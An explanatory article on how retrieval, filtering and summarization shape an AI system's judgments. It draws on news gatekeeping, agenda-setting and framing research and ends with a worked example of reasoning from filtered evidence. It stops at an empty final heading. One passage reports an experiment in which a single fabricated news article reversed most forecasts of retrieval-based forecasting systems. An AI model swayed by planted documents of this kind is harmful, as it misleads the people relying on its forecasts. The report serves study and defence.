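# How source selection and summarization in retrieval shape an AI system's beliefs

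## How a retrieval system gets from a question to a judgment

A retrieval-augmented system combines a language model with a search that finds documents, and the model answers from those documents as well as from its training. Examples include chat assistants that search the web, tools that answer from a company's files, and programs that forecast elections or share prices from the news. Much of the process between question and answer consists of leaving material out. The search returns a few dozen documents out of millions, a filter drops some of those, and a summarizer shortens the rest. The model that answers receives only what remains, so its answer can be wrong even if every sentence it receives is true.

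A language model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a large body of text well. Its knowledge is fixed when training stops. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of information a model then lacks. Developers call the date at which a model's knowledge ends its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, so that model lacked most of the summer's news at release.

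Models do not reliably detect the gap in their knowledge after their training cutoff. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, asked two models about 20 major events after their cutoffs. Every answer either disclaimed knowledge of the event or was made up. One of the models correctly answered all 20 questions about events before its cutoff. Further training on newer text could fill the gap in principle, but it requires access to the parameters, which sellers of closed models do not give, and according to Tang and colleagues it also damages existing abilities. Supplying documents with the question avoids both problems.

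### One question, step by step

Halawi and colleagues built a system that uses news to forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. Its models are now old, but the paper includes the prompts and settings for each step, and later systems rearrange these steps more than they replace them.

One question in their data comes from Metaculus, a site where people forecast public events. The question, "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?", opened on 17 April 2023. SpaceX had received the launch licence for Starship, its large rocket, on 14 April. A frozen valve stopped a launch attempt on the 17th, and the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it would be "retrying in a few days". The answer would be Yes only if the rocket left the pad intact and under its own power by the end of 30 April.

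The system first needs a date to treat as today, because the outcomes of these questions are already known and an unrestricted search could return articles that report them. The researchers pick up to five dates per question, close together at first and wider apart later, and accept only articles published between the question's opening and the chosen date. For the Starship question, their formula puts two dates at roughly 18 and 19 April. The other three fall after 20 April, when the rocket lifted off and the question resolved Yes, so the researchers would discard them. This window already limits what the model can read. It excludes a 14 April article about the launch licence, so the model learns of the licence only because the question's background text or a later article mentions it.

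Next, a language model writes search queries, six from each of two prompts. One prompt asks for queries directly, which might produce "Starship launch date" or "Starship frozen valve". The other asks the model to write sub-questions first and then search for those, which might lead to queries about the terms of the licence or the weather in South Texas. The researchers added the sub-question prompt because direct queries missed side considerations. For a question about an election, direct queries focused on the polls, while the sub-questions also covered campaign finances and the economy.

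With the original question added, that makes up to thirteen queries. The system sends each query to two news search services and takes the top ten articles from each, using the service's default ranking. This gives at most 260 articles, though overlap between queries will bring the real number well below that. A cheaper model then scores each article from 1 to 6 for relevance to the question, and the system drops those that score 3 or less.

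The cheaper model also summarizes each remaining article in at most 100 words. Its prompt contains the forecasting question and an instruction to keep any detail that would help answer it. Retrieved articles in one sample averaged roughly 800 words, so a typical summary is at most about an eighth as long as its article. The system passes on no more than fifteen summaries, the most relevant first. The models that judge the question therefore read up to about 1,500 words, drawn from a possible 260 articles.

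To judge a question, the model follows steps set out in a prompt. With the best prompt, it restates the question, gives reasons for No and for Yes, rates the strength of each, and settles on an initial probability. It then checks whether that number is overconfident or underconfident, considers how often such events happen in general, and outputs a final probability. The system collects six of these forecasts, three from a standard model under three different prompts and three from a version the researchers had trained further on successful forecasts.

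The system combines the six forecasts using a kind of trimmed mean, which halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and shares the removed weight among the other five. Suppose the forecasts for Starship were 0.60, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.95. The plain average would be 0.75, but halving the weight of the 0.95 would lower the result to 0.73. Averaging evens out differences in how the models weigh the evidence, but it can't recover an article that the search missed, because all six forecasts rest on the same summaries.

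The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Metaculus crowd began at 0.725 on the Starship question, which gives:

- Starship lifts off in time: (0.725 − 1)² = 0.076
- Starship does not: (0.725 − 0)² = 0.526

A lower score is better, and the score for a set of questions is the average over all of them. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting certainty gives 0.30. Halawi and colleagues' system averaged 0.179 on its test questions, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. The score on a single question is nearly useless as a sign of sound judgment, since a system that read one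 misleading article and jumped to 0.95 would have beaten the crowd on the Starship question.

### Matching a query to a document

When a query arrives, a search engine searches an index, a copy of the documents prepared in advance, rather than the whole web. Retrieval systems usually split these documents into passages. A query cannot find a document that is not in the index. Two methods of matching are common, and they miss different things.

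Keyword search looks for the words of the query in the text. BM25, the standard formula, scores a passage higher for containing a rare word than a common one, and higher for repeated mentions, up to a point. It takes little compute and is still hard to beat on names, part numbers and other exact strings, but it handles paraphrase poorly. The query "Starship liftoff" does not match a passage about "SpaceX's giant rocket" and its "maiden flight" because they share no words.

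Embedding search can find relevant passages even when they use different words from the query. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the query in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. "Liftoff" and "maiden flight" end up near each other, but so do many things that a reader would want to keep apart. A search for one particular booster may well return passages about similar boosters, because texts about rocket boosters are alike in meaning.

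Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the two rankings. A common way to merge them gives each passage points for its place in each list, so that a passage near the top of both outranks one near the top of only one. Tang and colleagues call this hybrid a robust default. It still misses passages that neither search ranks highly.

### Pipelines and agents

Halawi's system is a fixed pipeline because its designers decided in advance how many queries it writes and what happens to the results. According to *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrievers for search agents, early retrieval systems typically searched once for the question as given, while later ones can search, examine the results and search again. Under Tang and colleagues' definition, the one used here, such a system is an agent if the model itself decides at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Searching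 repeatedly is not enough, since a designer can also write a fixed loop.

On the Starship question, an agent that finds a report of a new attempt planned for 20 April can then search for that day's weather. A fixed pipeline writes all its queries before it sees any article, so it can't replace poor ones.

The AIA Forecaster (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) runs several agents on each question. Each one searches the news independently and bases new queries on earlier results. The reconstruction tested in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) has ten agents, with up to six searches each and five passages per search, or as many as 300 passages for one question, counting repeats. A supervising model then looks for points on which the agents disagree and runs a few more searches to settle them.

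Alur and colleagues needed several agents because single runs were unstable. One run would miss a key fact that another found, or stick to a wrong base rate. Averaging helps more here than in Halawi's system because the agents have read different articles, so one may find what another missed by chance. It can't fix gaps that all the agents share, such as an outlet missing from their common news source.

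Agents also bring a risk, because their later queries depend on their early results. If the first articles an agent happens to read describe the scrubbed launch as an engineering failure, its next queries will probably be about valves rather than the launch schedule. The path also differs between runs, so anyone who wants to know why the system retrieved what it did has to reconstruct each run separately. Tang and colleagues concede that a fixed sequence may take less compute and be more reliable for simple questions.

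### What "belief" means for such a system

Here, a system's belief means the answer or probability it outputs on a question when given a particular set of documents. The term makes no claim about inner experience. A belief need not last beyond the conversation, because retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. For example, a model whose training ended in 2022 may put the chance of liftoff at 0.8 after reading fifteen summaries, but in a new conversation without them, it has no information about the frozen valve.

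*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether models act on something like a belief. If a model does, one number per case should predict all its responses about that case. The researchers took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments) and gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests about each case. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The prediction largely held for the most capable models, where a number inferred from some of the responses ranked the remaining ones correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. It worked much less well for weak models. The probability that a capable model states outright was a fairly good measure of the inferred number, which is the practical reason for treating stated probabilities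 as beliefs. Beliefs also changed while a model reasoned, so one has to specify whether a belief belongs to the model in general or, as with retrieval, to one run of it with particular text in view.

Two runs can give the same probability but differ in how much new evidence would change it. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both expect heads with probability 0.5. After one more head, the standard calculation moves the first person to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this. The models saw 64 tosses either as the full sequence or as the totals of heads and tails, which are the same evidence for an ideal reasoner, and then saw new tosses to measure how far their estimates moved. Depending on the model, the full sequence had the same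 weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, and the totals had the same weight as 9 to 151. When a model first reasoned in writing and wrote down the counts, the weight was close to the correct 64 for both forms.

Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer but not the evidence behind it, and work out how strong that evidence is each time from whatever text they reread. Coin tosses are very different from news articles, but if the finding carries over, a summary could lead to the same forecast as the full article and still change how easily the next article shifts that forecast.

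### Three ways for the documents to mislead

A retrieval system's judgment can depend on which articles it reads, even when those articles are true. Zhang and Stadie showed several current forecasting systems one invented news article and found that it could reverse most of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. Defences against fabrication look for fakes or limit the influence of any one document. A less noticed result of the same experiment is that a genuine article shown the same way also changed forecasts, about a third as often.

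The retrieved articles can also all be accurate and still favour one answer more than the full body of reporting does. Any part of source selection can cause this skew, including the index, the queries, the ranking and the choice of which pages to open, and so can the relevance filter. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI assistants with Google News by asking each for the latest news on 24 topics. Over a week, the assistants returned articles from far fewer distinct outlets than Google News did. Using fewer outlets does not necessarily slant the coverage, but it makes the coverage depend more on which outlets are chosen.

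The remaining fault is a skewed summary of a sound set of documents. An article on the Starship delay might report the licence, the frozen valve and the plan to retry within days. One summary of it might read, "SpaceX called off Monday's Starship launch after a valve froze," and another, "SpaceX has its launch licence and plans another Starship attempt within days." Both are true, but a forecaster who saw only the first would probably lean a different way from one who saw only the second. Accuracy checks can, at least in principle, catch a fabricated story, but they give no protection against skewed summaries or skewed selection, because the fault in both lies in what is left out.

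## What research on news found about selection and framing

Researchers have studied skewed selection and presentation in journalism for more than seventy years. They have recorded how editors choose stories, compared coverage with actual events, and run experiments on how both selection and presentation affect audiences. People who study AI systems have borrowed the vocabulary and often expect a model to respond as a reader does. Some of the findings about news have held up much better than others.

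### How an event becomes news

The wire editor of a newspaper in 1949 had much the same problem as a retrieval system, because three news agencies sent him far more than his pages could hold. White (1964), in *The "Gatekeeper"*, first published in 1950, followed one such editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, for a week at a morning paper in the American Midwest. White used "gatekeeper" in the psychologist Kurt Lewin's sense, to mean whoever decides whether an item gets past a certain point in a channel. Mr. Gates kept every dispatch he rejected and wrote his reason on it at the end of the night. He printed 1,297 of roughly 12,000 column inches, about a tenth.

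In about a third of his notes, the editor dismissed the story itself, usually as dull or trivial. One read "He's too Red". The rest mostly concerned space, timing and competing versions of the same event. A story that could have made the front page at half past seven might not get in at eleven, when little room remained. A system that ranks all its articles before cutting the list avoids this timing problem. When two agencies covered the same event, the editor nearly always took the version with fewer figures and statistics. A system may also favor such versions, leaving out the figures that a forecaster often needs most.

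Mr. Gates did not describe his own preferences very well. He told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", but by White's count he printed about 7% of the human interest copy he received and 11% of all copy. The agencies sent a lot of human interest copy that week, much of it about the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary, so he had a lot to discard. An American cardinal had complained that the agencies were not telling readers about restrictions on the correspondents there. All three agencies carried the complaint, but it stayed out of the paper because Mr. Gates chose from all three agencies' copy and rejected every version, two of them as propaganda.

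In *The Structure of Foreign News*, Galtung and Ruge (1965) proposed a more general account of what editors look for, listing twelve factors that help an event become news. Researchers now call these factors news values. An event has a better chance if it unfolds between two issues of the paper, if its meaning is clear, if it is unexpected, if it involves powerful countries or famous people, if a reporter can describe it as the act of named individuals, and if it is bad. Because of the timing factor, newspapers tend to report a dam's inauguration rather than the years of construction before it. Bad news can meet several of these conditions at once. For example, a house that took months to build can burn down between two editions, and few people will disagree that the fire was bad.

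Galtung and Ruge hypothesized that journalists select events for the properties that make them newsworthy, then emphasize those properties in their reports, and that both the selection and the emphasis are repeated at each step from event to reader. They counted seven or eight steps between a foreign event and a Norwegian newspaper. A retrieval system adds a search engine, a filter and a summarizer to the end of this chain.

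They also supposed that an event weak in one property must be strong in another to become news. For example, ordinary people in a distant country seldom make the news unless something terrible happens to them, and the rest of the news from there is about leaders. In four Norwegian papers' coverage of the Congo crisis of 1960, top Congolese leaders appeared in 47% of news items and top Belgian leaders in 15%. Someone who knew the Congo only from those papers could easily be wrong about ordinary life there, and so could a model that had retrieved only those articles.

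The evidence for this theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Galtung and Ruge studied three foreign crises and, as Harcup and O'Neill (2001) point out in *What Is News?*, acknowledged that they had hypothesized the factors without demonstrating them. *International News*, a later critique, objected that tests of the theory neglected data from outside the media. This is a serious gap because researchers can't tell what editors left out from what they printed. White's study was better in this respect because it included the dispatches an editor rejected. The builder of a retrieval system can do the same by logging what each step discards.

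### Coverage and what people think important

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw studied the audience rather than the editors. Agenda-setting is the way the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important people think it is. In the weeks before the 1968 American presidential election, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked each voter to name two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political content of nine news sources that served the town, from the Durham papers to the CBS and NBC evening news, and classified items as major or minor by length and position.

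Voters most often named the issues that the media stressed most. The correlation was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Correlations this high need some discounting because they compare voters as a group with the media as a group, over a short list of issues (five, in the paper's tables). Correlations for single outlets ranged from 0.96 for major items in the New York Times down to 0.30 in Time and Newsweek.

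A correlation also doesn't show the direction of influence. Voters and editors might both have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been following their readers. McCombs and Shaw thought neither likely, since few voters see a national campaign except through the media and none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. They also checked whether voters who leaned towards a candidate were following only the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched all the news better than the news about their own party. But McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that they had not proved that news coverage affected voters' priorities.

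An experiment can settle the direction of causation. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch television news on four consecutive days. The residents believed they were watching recordings of the previous evening's news, but the researchers had edited the tapes, adding real stories from an archive and cutting others. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four added stories, totalling eighteen minutes, about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw no stories about defence. The first group ranked defence sixth among eight national problems before the broadcasts and second afterwards. Its rank in the other group did not change.

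In a second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second in importance among people who saw stories about it, and defence likewise rose from sixth to fourth. Twenty-one minutes of stories about inflation had no effect, which the researchers attributed to viewers already rating its importance at 18.5 on a scale that ended at 20. The groups were tiny, and the researchers randomized whole viewing sessions instead of individuals, so chance could have affected the results more than the number of participants suggests. Still, the two experiments, run three months apart, showed the same pattern.

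Iyengar and colleagues also found an effect they called priming. When viewers judged the president's overall performance, they gave more weight to problems that had been prominent in the news. Iyengar and Kinder later collected this work in a book, *News That Matters*. Priming is the more worrying of the two effects for a system that outputs judgments. A forecasting question already fixes the topic, so how important the model thinks the topic is hardly matters. The answer depends much more on which considerations the model weighs most heavily, and retrieving ten articles about rocket valves but only one about the launch schedule might change those weights.

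Many later studies have also found agenda-setting, though it was weaker than in the original study. Wanta and Ghanem pooled 90 studies in *Effects of Agenda Setting* (2007) and found an average correlation of 0.53 between the media's priorities and the public's. Most of this evidence is correlational, like the original, so it also leaves doubt about whether the media shape the public's priorities or follow them.

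### Coverage and what people think common

People might also judge how often something happens by how much coverage it gets. Combs and Slovic (1979) compared reports of death in two newspapers, on opposite coasts of the United States, with official statistics. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarizes the results. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases also killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but homicide got about three times as many articles, which tended to be more than twice as long.

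News coverage of causes of death is still out of proportion to the number of people they kill. According to Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), heart disease and cancer caused 56% of American deaths from fifteen selected causes in 2023 and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half, though terrorism killed 16 people in the country that year. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, describe a study by Calvin Isch of 823,406 articles published from 1999 to 2020. Isch counted one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

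Our World in Data examined the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News, and found that their shares of coverage were much alike. This suggests that a mix of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets is less certain to give a balanced picture than is commonly thought. The mix may correct for how outlets treat a subject, but it can't supply subjects that they all leave out.

Slovic and colleagues reported that people's beliefs about causes of death were skewed in the same direction as newspaper coverage. People's estimates of the deaths from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the deaths the papers reported. With the true death rates held constant, the correlation was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. They warned that coverage and beliefs might influence each other. Textbook writers have been less careful, and the claim that the media distort our sense of what kills people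 became a standard example in psychology.

The finding that people overestimate dramatic causes of death has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original American data along with two later datasets, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates. The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three, but people overestimated them relative to less dramatic causes only in the American data. With the three datasets pooled, the evidence favoured no such distortion by about seven to one. The best predictor of people's estimates was the number of cases they could recall among people they knew. Pachur suggests that people can discount a sample when they doubt its usefulness, and that here they relied on their own acquaintances instead of the news. Only two replications met the criteria, and the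 analysis compared rankings, which can miss finer errors. Even so, skewed news coverage does not by itself prove that a person's or a model's beliefs are skewed, so the beliefs have to be measured.

### The same facts in a different frame

Agenda-setting researchers first studied which issues the news covers, and later which attributes of an issue it stresses. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw note in *Agenda-Setting Research* (2004) that this brought them close to the study of framing. The usual definition of framing comes from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral evaluation or remedy. A report that calls a scrubbed rocket launch an engineering failure promotes a different explanation from one that calls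 it a routine precaution, and readers of the two reports may expect delays of different lengths.

Researchers distinguish two forms of framing. Equivalence framing changes the wording but keeps the information the same. Emphasis framing stresses some true aspects of an issue over others, so the audience receives different information.

The classic case of equivalence framing is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). An unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the participant must choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read these options:

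- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

A second group read these:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

Programmes A and C are the same, since saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, and B and D are also the same. In the first group 72% chose A, but in the second only 22% chose C. Describing the outcomes as lives saved led most people to choose the certain outcome, while describing them as deaths led most to gamble.

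Kühberger's *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (1998) pooled 136 papers on choices of this kind, with nearly 30,000 participants, and found a small to moderate effect. The disease problem produces a larger effect than most. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, But Limited* (2022) pooled 138 experiments on political framing, which is mainly a matter of emphasis. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in the more realistic studies where people encountered competing frames.

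That last result fits earlier findings by James Druckman and Dennis Chong on the limits of framing. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman attributed the same framed message to either a source people found credible or one they did not. For example, he attributed a message about government help for the poor to either the former general Colin Powell or the talk-show host Jerry Springer. The frame moved opinions only when the source was credible. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman gave people opposing frames on urban growth and on a rally by an extremist group, and varied how strong the frames were and how often people saw them. The strength of a frame affected opinions more than repetition did. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it.

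### What carries over to a model

Unlike these readers, a model does not skim or tire, so inattention does not weaken a headline's effect on it, but it also does not miss a caveat in the ninth paragraph for that reason. Space is limited at an earlier stage, because a system like Halawi and colleagues' passes on at most fifteen summaries. Each summary about one side of a question can therefore displace one about another, much as stories competed for space on Mr. Gates's page.

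Training can leave a model with firm expectations, even though it has no party loyalty in the human sense. The New Haven result on inflation suggests a rough parallel. Viewers who already rated the problem near the top of the scale had little room to rate it higher, and retrieved news may likewise move a model little where training has left it almost certain of an answer. Where training left it unsure, or the question concerns events after its cutoff, its answer depends almost entirely on the retrieved documents.

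Pachur's participants could draw on the people they knew, which a model can't do. A model may still do well on causes of death, because the official statistics are widely published and it has probably read many of them, but few other questions have such statistics. If someone asks how often ceasefires of a certain kind hold and nobody has compiled the figures, a model may have to estimate from the cases it has read about, and by Galtung and Ruge's account a ceasefire that collapses is more newsworthy than one that quietly lasts. Whether models discount such a sample, as people seem to in Pachur's analysis, has to be tested on models themselves.

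### Chinese headlines and four models

Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested framing directly in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. They first collected 63,926 Chinese headlines published between January and September 2026 by the news agencies Xinhua and China News Service and the website Jingchu Net. They graded each headline on five levels, from plain description to a combination of several kinds of manipulation. The top two levels, which start at suspense and threat, accounted for 6.8% of Xinhua's headlines, 10.1% of China News Service's and 17.2% of Jingchu Net's. Health had the highest share of any topic, at 25.2%. The most common device was a shocking number, which appeared in about a fifth of all headlines.

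The survey showed what framing looks like in practice. The experiment was much smaller, with 30 real events and 30 invented ones. For each event, Zhou and Zhang wrote five headlines: a neutral one, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one that presented the event positively, and one in the passive voice. They also collected 29 pairs of published headlines, one objective and one manipulative. Four Chinese models, each from a different model family, rated every headline five times on five-point scales for how misleading it was and how severe the event was. In another condition, the models also received the body of the article.

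Every model's severity ratings followed the frame. The first three numeric columns below show point differences from the objective headline, and the last shows the share of the severity bias that the article body removed.

| Model | Emotional headline | Positive headline | Published manipulative headline | Bias removed by article body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +0.65 | −0.47 | +0.19 | 75% |
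| Dots | +0.88 | −0.52 | +0.54 | 80% |
| MiMo | +0.76 | −0.47 | +0.39 | 54% |
| LongCat | +0.71 | −0.34 | +0.32 | 64% |

A shift of 0.65 to 0.88 is substantial on a scale with only four points between its ends. The published headlines moved the ratings less than the ones written for the experiment did, which suggests that the largest figures overstate the effect of a typical manipulative headline.

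The models also rated the slanted headlines as more misleading. A negative verb added between 0.33 points (LongCat) and 1.06 (DeepSeek), and emotional wording had about the same effect. Zhou and Zhang count this as another framing effect, but it is partly desirable, since a headline that distorts an event is more misleading. However, the same models also rated the events under the emotional headlines as more severe, so detecting the slant did not cancel its effect.

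Some of the severity shift may not be a mistake. A reader who has only a headline can reasonably treat alarmed wording as weak evidence of an alarming event, and the emotional version also contained a number that might be informative. The condition that included the article body is the fairer test, because the body supplies the facts and the headline's tone should add little. In that condition, the bias shrank but stayed above zero in all four models. If the percentages in the table apply to the emotional headlines, about 0.16 to 0.35 points remained.

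Memory of the events is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the invented events gave similar results. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge other weaknesses. Several headlines changed more than one thing at a time, so the effect of the emotional words can't be separated from that of the number. They report the differences without confidence intervals, and they tested only four models on Chinese news. Twenty people who rated headlines for the real events found those with a negative verb 0.76 points more misleading than the neutral ones. That difference is within the models' range, but the sample is too small to show that models and people are equally susceptible.

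In a retrieval system, the practical danger is in any step where a model judges an article by its title, such as when an agent chooses which search results to open. Giving the model the article's text at that step is a simple improvement, but it doesn't address slant in the text itself or framing that an AI summarizer adds later. Rating severity also differs from forecasting, where the model has a definite question to answer and usually several articles to weigh. Zhou and Zhang's main comparisons used one headline at a time, so they don't show whether opposing frames weaken each other in a model as they do in people.

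## Deciding what an undistorted judgment would be

To say that retrieval skewed a judgment, we need some idea of what the judgment should have been. A better standard than the outcome of a single question is the judgment that correct reasoning would reach from the same documents, allowing for how they came to be retrieved. Rival standards apply to the documents instead, and would give each side equal space, divide the space in proportion to expert opinion or evidence, or let the user choose the sources. The correct-reasoning standard is the most defensible for questions with a definite answer, but it requires knowledge that a retrieval system seldom has.

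### Reasoning from filtered evidence

Evidence is filtered if it reaches the judge through a process more likely to pass some findings than others. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on why the speaker mentioned those three:

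- If the speaker picked the three tosses in advance, it is 89%.
- If the speaker names every toss that came up heads, the other seven were tails, and it is 6%.
- If the speaker always names three heads at random when there are at least three, it is 59%.

The listener has learned the results of three tosses, and also that a speaker following some rule chose to report them. The Monty Hall puzzle works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If the host opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, switching wins half the time. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

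### A worked example

Suppose a system has to forecast whether two companies will complete a merger this year. About one such deal in ten goes through, so the starting probability, or prior, is 10%. Each development in the talks favours the merger 60% of the time if it is going to happen and 40% of the time if it isn't. The companies tend to announce good news and keep quiet about setbacks, so the press reports 90% of favourable developments and 30% of unfavourable ones. The system stops after reading eight reports, six of which are favourable.

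The calculation below assumes that the developments are independent given the outcome, that the cut-off selects reports regardless of which outcome they support, and that each report covers a different development. Counting several reports of the same development as independent evidence would be a further error.

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A system that ignores selection treats each report as a randomly chosen development, so a favourable report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and an unfavourable one by 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. The two unfavourable reports cancel two of the favourable ones. The remaining four favourable reports multiply the odds by 1.5⁴ = 5.06, which raises them to 0.111 × 5.06 = 0.56, a probability of 36%.

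Allowing for selection means asking how often a *published report* would be favourable in each case:

| | Merger will happen | Merger won't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Development is favourable and reported | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Development is unfavourable and reported | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Share of reports that are favourable | 0.54/0.66 = 0.818 | 0.36/0.54 = 0.667 |

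A favourable report now multiplies the odds by only 0.818/0.667 = 1.227, while an unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.182/0.333 = 0.545. Six favourable and two unfavourable reports together multiply the odds by 3.417 × 0.298 = 1.017, so the probability is still about 10%. The odds barely change because six favourable reports out of eight is between the roughly 6.5 a reader should expect if the merger is coming and the 5.3 they should expect if it isn't.

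Although every report in the example is true, the uncorrected forecast is more than three times too high. Over many such questions, forecasts of 36% would average a Brier score of about 0.158, compared with 0.091 for forecasts of 10%.

The cut-off matters because it fixes the number of reports. Suppose instead that the system had read everything the press published, and there were only eight reports. The correct answer would then depend on how many developments the system knew there had been. With eight, nothing would be missing and the answer would be 36%. With ten, the two missing developments would probably be setbacks, and the answer would fall to 24%. With fourteen, it would be 8%. In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an advocate arguing that a box contains a diamond. The listener's probability should rise with each good point and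 drop when the advocate stops, since stopping shows that the advocate has no more points to make. Stopping because the time is up shows much less.

### When the reporting rates are unknown

A real system would not know the 0.9 and the 0.3. With the number of reports fixed, only the ratio between the two rates matters, but the answer is very sensitive to it. The same eight reports give these forecasts:

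| Chance of reporting a favourable development, relative to an unfavourable one | Forecast |
|---|---|
| One-third | 74% |
| Half | 62% |
| Equal | 36% |
| Twice | 16% |
| Three times (the example) | 10% |
| Five times | 6% |

The direction of the correction is also not obvious. Companies promote good news, but bad news is newsworthy, and if the press preferred to report setbacks, six favourable reports would be much stronger evidence than they seem.

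A system that finds ratios of one-third, one and three equally plausible should weight each ratio by how well it predicts the reports, because the reports are also evidence about the press. Six favourable reports out of eight would be surprising from a press that avoids good news and quite ordinary from one that prefers it. This weighting gives a forecast of 15%, whereas a simple average of the three forecasts would wrongly give 40%.

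Reading more articles does not solve the problem. Suppose that two-thirds of a thousand reports are favourable. That share could come from a doomed merger covered by a press three times as likely to report good news as bad news, or from a successful merger covered by a press only a third more likely to do so. To tell these apart, the system needs information about how the press selects what to report, such as how often it reported setbacks in past deals whose full history is now public.

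The corrected forecast also depends on the prior. Someone who started at 30% would still be at about 30% after the corrected calculation. The standard determines how far a given set of reports should move a forecast, so two people who both meet it can still disagree because they started with different priors.

### How people handle what they don't see

People often make the uncorrected calculation even when they know the selection rule exactly. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer draw six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others only if needed to show at least three. Participants had to answer questions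 about this rule correctly before they could start.

In one task, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were hidden, so both had to be below 100, where the possible values average 70. The best estimate was therefore (520 + 140)/6 = 110, while the average of the visible numbers was 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group that saw 70 in place of each hidden number, the median was 110.

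Enke scored answers on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Participants who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. Few people consistently made a partial correction. For 60% of participants, the most typical answer matched either the correct calculation or complete neglect of the hidden numbers. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong selection neglect in a game where people learned about investments from other people's results.

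People could neglect the missing numbers because they find the correction difficult or because they never think about those numbers. Enke's follow-up experiments point mostly to the second explanation. When the computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no skew to correct, people neglected them just as much. Harder arithmetic with the visible numbers increased neglect, even though the hidden ones were no harder to infer. A short on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut neglect by about half, while feedback on six earlier tasks had no visible effect.

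### How models handle it

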